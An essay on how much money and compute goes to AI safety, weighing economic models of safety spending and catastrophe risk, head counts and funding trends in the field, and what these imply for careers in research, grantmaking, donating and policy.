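Spending nothing on safety is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones tests for this by multiplying the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate by the number of years, then by the value of eliminating all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the first dollar returns about three dollars. It would return 30 cents if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or 60 cents if the risk stayed at 1% but spending were a fifth as effective. In either case, a safety share of zero would not be a sign of underfunding.

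So the result depends on Jones's assumption about how effective spending is. In the simulations, the fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 99%. Nobody has measured anything like this. Expected safety philanthropy for 2026 is about 0.006% of US GDP, so even good evidence on what current grants achieve would be a poor guide to the effect of spending thousands of times more. Jones's opening comparison with Covid-19 doesn't help either. The US gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, but Jones acknowledges that there is little sense that this was the right amount.

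### What it is worth to avoid a catastrophe

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner, choosing on behalf of everyone, would accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk. They find that the planner would pay a lot even if the risk were low. If nothing could reduce the risk to zero, the planner might prefer not to develop AI that can replace all human labour.

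How much to spend on safety depends on how much good extreme wealth can do. Growiec and Prettner's main results assume that wellbeing levels off as people get richer, so no amount of wealth makes up for a serious chance of extinction. If wellbeing can rise without limit, a rich enough future can justify developing AI despite that risk, although the planner in their model would still pay a great deal to make it safer.

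They conclude that there is "an alarming underinvestment" in safety and alignment research. Their result is strong evidence that removing the risk would be valuable, but the case for spending more on research also requires evidence that the research would reduce the risk.

Even without that evidence, we can calculate how effective a programme would have to be to break even. If each life is valued at $10 million, a $10 billion programme breaks even if it saves 1,000 lives on average. For a catastrophe that would kill every American, the programme would need to lower the probability by about three in a million. If the initial risk is 1%, that is a relative reduction of 0.03%.

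A reduction of three in a million is small, and someone who thinks the risk is 1% should probably expect a competent $10 billion programme to achieve it. But no experiment could detect a change that small, so the judgment depends on whether the research seems likely to work. A programme that breaks even also isn't necessarily the best use of the money, because a different safety programme might reduce the risk ten times as much.

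### Whether customers or research should give up the compute

Extra safety research needs chips that are already in use for other work. Gan models a laboratory that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Anthropic's 6% is a share of R&D compute only. If R&D takes 60% of the company's total compute, safety gets 3.6% of the total, somewhat less than the 5% Gan assumes.

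The model covers 18 months in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming the top human experts. If development runs at full speed, the chance of permanently losing control of AI in the model is 75%. Gan takes this from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating AI development. In the model, a regulator can then move compute to safety, as long as customers don't lose more than about two months' worth of service.

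Taking a constant share of compute from customers raises safety's share from 5% to 14.8% and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the safety research early lowers the chance to 51%, because early discoveries protect against everything that comes later. If the chance at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, doing more of the research early lowers it to 14%.

Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives. But it also delays better models and the point when the laboratory no longer needs its research chips and can use them to serve customers. If customers could use most of those chips straight away, the delay would hurt them more than giving up some compute now, so the compute for safety should come from them. In the baseline, this is true when customers would end up with more than 63.5% of all compute. Below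 that share, capability research should give up some compute too.

The answer changes if research already uses a larger share of the laboratory's compute, because each percentage point taken from it then causes less delay. Above a research share of 63.5%, capability research is the better source no matter how many chips customers could use. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that its extra safety compute should come from capability research. But that 73% includes free users and Anthropic's own use of its models, so the true research share could be below the threshold. The threshold also depends on how quickly extra service is assumed to lose value to customers, and ranges from 43% to 240% as that assumption varies.

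Gan's risk estimates, like Jones's, depend on an assumption about how effective safety work is. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, an estimate that also comes from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The model is more useful for comparing ways to fund safety than for deciding how much safety to fund.

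### The proposal to spend a third

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed that safety and ethical use should get at least one third of the money spent on AI research and development. That is more than five times Anthropic's 6%, though the comparison is loose, because "ethical use" goes beyond the narrow definition of safety.

The same article cites an estimate that 1–3% of AI papers concern safety. Expensive chips don't distort this share, because each paper counts once whatever it cost. But like Finke's count of laboratory publications, this method misses unpublished capability research, so the true share may be lower.

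The one-third target is small by Jones's standard. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $12.4 billion on R&D compute in 2025, and a third of that is about $4 billion, less than 1% of the $520 billion from Jones's rough calculation. Anyone who accepts Jones's numbers should find the target far too low, but someone who doubts that safety research works could reasonably reject both the target and Jones's numbers.

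A practical advantage of a fixed share is that safety spending rises automatically when a company does more capability research. But it also gives the company a reason to relabel capability work as safety. The AI Futures Project proposes a minimum share of compute for safety, and would discourage relabeling by requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from that compute. A company that used its safety compute to build a better product would then be giving that work to its competitors.

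## What the figures imply for career choices

People often cite safety's low share of AI investment as a reason to work on AI safety. This applies the argument from neglectedness to workers instead of money. If the field receives little money, few people probably work in it, so one more should be able to do a lot of good.

The share describes the whole field, but the value of taking a particular job depends on how much one more person would add there. That depends on who would otherwise have done the job, and it can differ greatly between jobs in the same underfunded field. If a junior research post attracts ten excellent applicants, the person hired adds only the difference between themselves and the runner-up, plus whatever the runner-up does instead. If a research group has spent a year failing to find a head of operations, the person who finally takes the job adds much more.

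### How many people work on AI safety

McAleese estimated in September 2025 that AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical projects.

McAleese searched for safety organisations online, partly with Google's Gemini Deep Research tool, and estimated their staff from their websites. This method misses people who study safety at organisations that don't call themselves safety organisations. McAleese listed 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but someone there put the number at about 18. Other entries are too high, such as those for Apart Research, a nonprofit that appears twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another.

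McAleese's technical list has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Those numbers are consistent with Olson's remark that the people focused on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, but a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving thinks McAleese undercounted lab staff.

### Talent, money or leadership

McAleese's funding overview suggests testing whether people or money are scarcer by asking whether the field would gain more from one extra talented person or from that person's salary, say $100,000. If there are many good candidates and little money, the salary is worth more, because an organisation can use it to hire one of them. If good candidates are rare and funders have plenty of money, the person is worth more, because the money would otherwise go unspent.

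80,000 Hours has argued that talent is scarcer than money, since raising money can be quick but finding and training good researchers takes years. McAleese replies that the shortage of talent may come from a shortage of money for training. A shortage of talent can also limit funding, when donors hold back because they see too few promising projects.

Leadership may be scarcer than money or talent. In summer 2023 SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, accepted about 60 of 460 applicants (13%). Because the programme cost less than $1 million and turned away most applicants, McAleese doubted that a lack of money or applicants limited it, and guessed that a lack of good mentors and organisers did. Overall, McAleese thought that shortages of money, talent and leadership all held the field back.

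MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives better evidence of how many applicants would make good researchers than the number of applications alone. The programme received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers (5.7%). Mentors reviewed 804 applicants and ranked 189, of whom 63 went on the waiting list. These 63 are a real surplus of applicants whom mentors thought good enough to rank, equal to half the number of offers but far smaller than the 2,000 or so rejections. This could be an underestimate, because language models scored the applications before any mentor saw them.

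In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many technical organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise more juniors, even when they had the money to hire them, so they hired people who could already work alone.

Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000–2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. That is about twice the number of workers McAleese counted in the whole field a year earlier. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet some take fewer people than they have room for.

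Money was the tighter limit for some organisations. In late 2024, a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund pointed out that over half of philanthropic AI safety money came from Good Ventures, the foundation that Coefficient Giving advises. Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work. The recommender guessed that organisations doing that work had access to only about a quarter of the philanthropic money, and that their projects had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good to get funded.

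That gap may have narrowed. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round recommended $63 million of grants, more than twice the upper end of its own estimate. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures, is providing $29 million of it. But small projects still struggle to get funding. Reviewers for grantmaking.ai, a new programme with $1 million to give, endorsed 91 of 581 applications. The programme funded 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round.

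### A fifteenfold rise in funding

Suppose each doubling of funding does the same amount of good, so that total good grows with the logarithm of funding. The good done by the next dollar is then inversely proportional to current funding. If funding rises fifteenfold, the next dollar does a fifteenth as much good as before, other things equal. A donor would have to give $150,000 to achieve what $10,000 used to.

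Philanthropy is expected to grow roughly fifteenfold between 2023 and 2026. The expected $1.8 billion is about 12 times McAleese's total for all sources in 2023 and 22 times what the three main funds gave.

The value of one more worker need not fall as far as the value of one more dollar. If the good done depends separately on the logarithm of money and the logarithm of the number of workers, the value of one more worker depends only on how many there already are. McAleese's count of workers rose 2.75-fold in three years, so the next worker would be worth about 36% as much as before, while the next dollar would be worth about 7%. A worker would then be worth more than five times as many dollars as before. This supports choosing direct work over donating, but the calculation treats all workers as interchangeable, and MATS's interviews suggest they aren't.

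Other things haven't stayed equal, either. AI has become far more capable since 2023, so there is more to test and perhaps less time to test it, which raises the value of both money and work. Grants that funders have promised but not yet paid haven't reduced the number of good projects left to fund. The logarithmic rule also assumes funders support the best projects first, which they can't do if nobody has proposed those projects or had time to read the proposals.

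### Grants per staff member

Dividing a funder's expected grants by the number of its safety staff gives a rough estimate of how much money each person handles. The summer edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) and Manifund's November update give quite different results.

| Funder | Summer estimate | Per person | November estimate | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion, 70 staff | $14 million | $1 billion, 75 staff | $13 million |
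| Longview Philanthropy | $350 million, 13 staff | $27 million | $200 million, 18 staff | $11 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million, 2 staff | $125 million | $250 million, 3 staff | $83 million |

Longview's figure fell by more than half, mainly because the compiler replaced a doubled half-year total with a target from Longview's old hiring materials. The OpenAI Foundation's staff count includes only people it has named publicly, and it hasn't published a list of the grants. Coefficient Giving's staff count of 75 includes a share of its operations and communications staff. Dividing by only the 43 people on its AI-focused grant teams would give $23 million per person.

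Very few people handle a large amount of AI safety grant money. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. While working at Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw plausible proposals rejected or delayed because the team was too busy to assess them. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and reports that the organization's hiring rounds routinely end with fewer hires than planned.

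Grants per person are an average, though, and a new grantmaker could add much less. One $160 million grant makes up 16% of Coefficient Giving's expected total, and an extra employee wouldn't have made it larger. Muehlhauser argues that without the new hire, the money usually sits in an account for another year. The hire mostly gets grants made sooner. If a grant made today does 20% more good than the same grant made next year, moving $30 million a year earlier is worth about as much as an extra $6 million. The grantmaker adds more if they also find founders for projects that would otherwise never have existed.

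The writer Scott Alexander objected in the comments that five well-known safety organisations could each use more money now. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do what the Survival and Flourishing Fund does, where part-time recommenders direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. Muehlhauser replied that some of these organisations want other funders, some of their extra spending would fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, and others are waiting for someone to assess them. This explains how a shortage of grantmakers can coexist with unfunded work, but it also means that lowering the bar or simplifying assessments might achieve some of what hiring more staff would.

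80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* recommends the career and discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. It warns that even entry-level jobs are hard to get without both safety knowledge and professional experience. But Muehlhauser, who was recruiting at the time, says several successful hires came straight from university or graduate school. In mid-October 2026, Coefficient Giving's careers page listed no open roles, so even if grantmakers were scarce, a good candidate might have had to look elsewhere.

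If funders have more money than good projects, founding an organisation that can use the money well should also become more valuable. Hazell thinks founding and expanding ambitious organisations is probably even more neglected than grantmaking. Coefficient Giving launched a programme for founders in September, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. But Żurek found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders, and guesses that only a few of the organisations founded each year have much impact. A new organisation also has to hire from the same small pool of senior researchers, so it may take them from groups that were using them well.

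### Donating from a high salary

The growth in funding most weakens the case for taking a well-paid job in order to donate. In *Preparing for a Flush Future*, Anschell (2026) expected much more money to reach causes like AI safety, and so predicted that this route would become less valuable and founding organisations more valuable.

The prospect of later donations from others is a reason for people who already have money to give it sooner. Jeff Kaufman made this argument about the wealth of Anthropic's staff, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* If a charity will have plenty of money next year, a donation helps it more now.

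An individual donor can also pay for things that a large foundation can't or won't. Foundations can't contribute to political campaigns, for example, and some think tanks outside the US don't want to appear influenced by an American funder. A donation that fills such a gap may do much more good per dollar than the average grant, but one that adds to a budget Coefficient Giving would have topped up anyway may do very little.

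McAleese's rule is that an employee costs about twice their salary, so someone who can donate $200,000 a year could pay for one researcher earning $100,000. Donating instead of doing research is probably a good choice for someone who would be an average junior researcher, especially if strong candidates are waiting for a place, but it is a bad one for someone who could supervise several juniors.

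### Research outside and inside laboratories

Outside the laboratories, the best opportunities are for experienced researchers and for people who can manage research. A good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, as Żurek points out, and can make several other people more productive. Senior operations staff are also hard to find. Many general posts attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none have what the employer wants. An experienced finance or legal manager may be able to move into the field without knowing much about AI safety, but a head of programmes usually needs that knowledge.

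A junior researcher faces more competition, and AI may make this worse. The organisations MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. They found that senior engineers got more out of AI tools because they could spot badly designed code that juniors often accepted. A fellowship can still be worthwhile if it leads to independent work, since employers trust a mentor who has worked with a candidate more than they trust interviews or publications.

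Laboratories pay their own safety staff, so more philanthropy doesn't directly create jobs there. Teichman distinguishes research posts, which test new safety methods, from posts that build those methods into products. The second kind of work involves making a model less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions, which people can't practise outside a leading laboratory. Laboratories often fill these posts with their own engineers, so an engineer already working on products there may have a better chance of moving into safety than someone coming from a fellowship.

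Before accepting a job at an AI lab, a candidate should ask how much computing power the team has, since too little would limit what they could contribute. They should also ask what the team would do without them and how much of its work the company would pay for anyway.

### Policy work

Policy jobs depend more on access than on money. A post may require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a move to Washington or Brussels. The managers MATS interviewed said that many technically strong candidates don't know how government works and can't learn it from reading alone. Żurek found signs of demand for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge.

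Policy isn't an easy way in for beginners. In MATS's summer 2026 round, 17 of the 445 people who chose the policy and strategy track received offers (3.8%), compared with 107 of 1,683 on the empirical research track (6.4%). Applicants could choose several tracks, so the groups overlap. A former congressional aide who learns the technical basics may have much better prospects than the average applicant on either track. There is little public information about which policy posts are going unfilled. The most detailed account Żurek found dates from 2023, so candidates would have to ask employers directly for current information.
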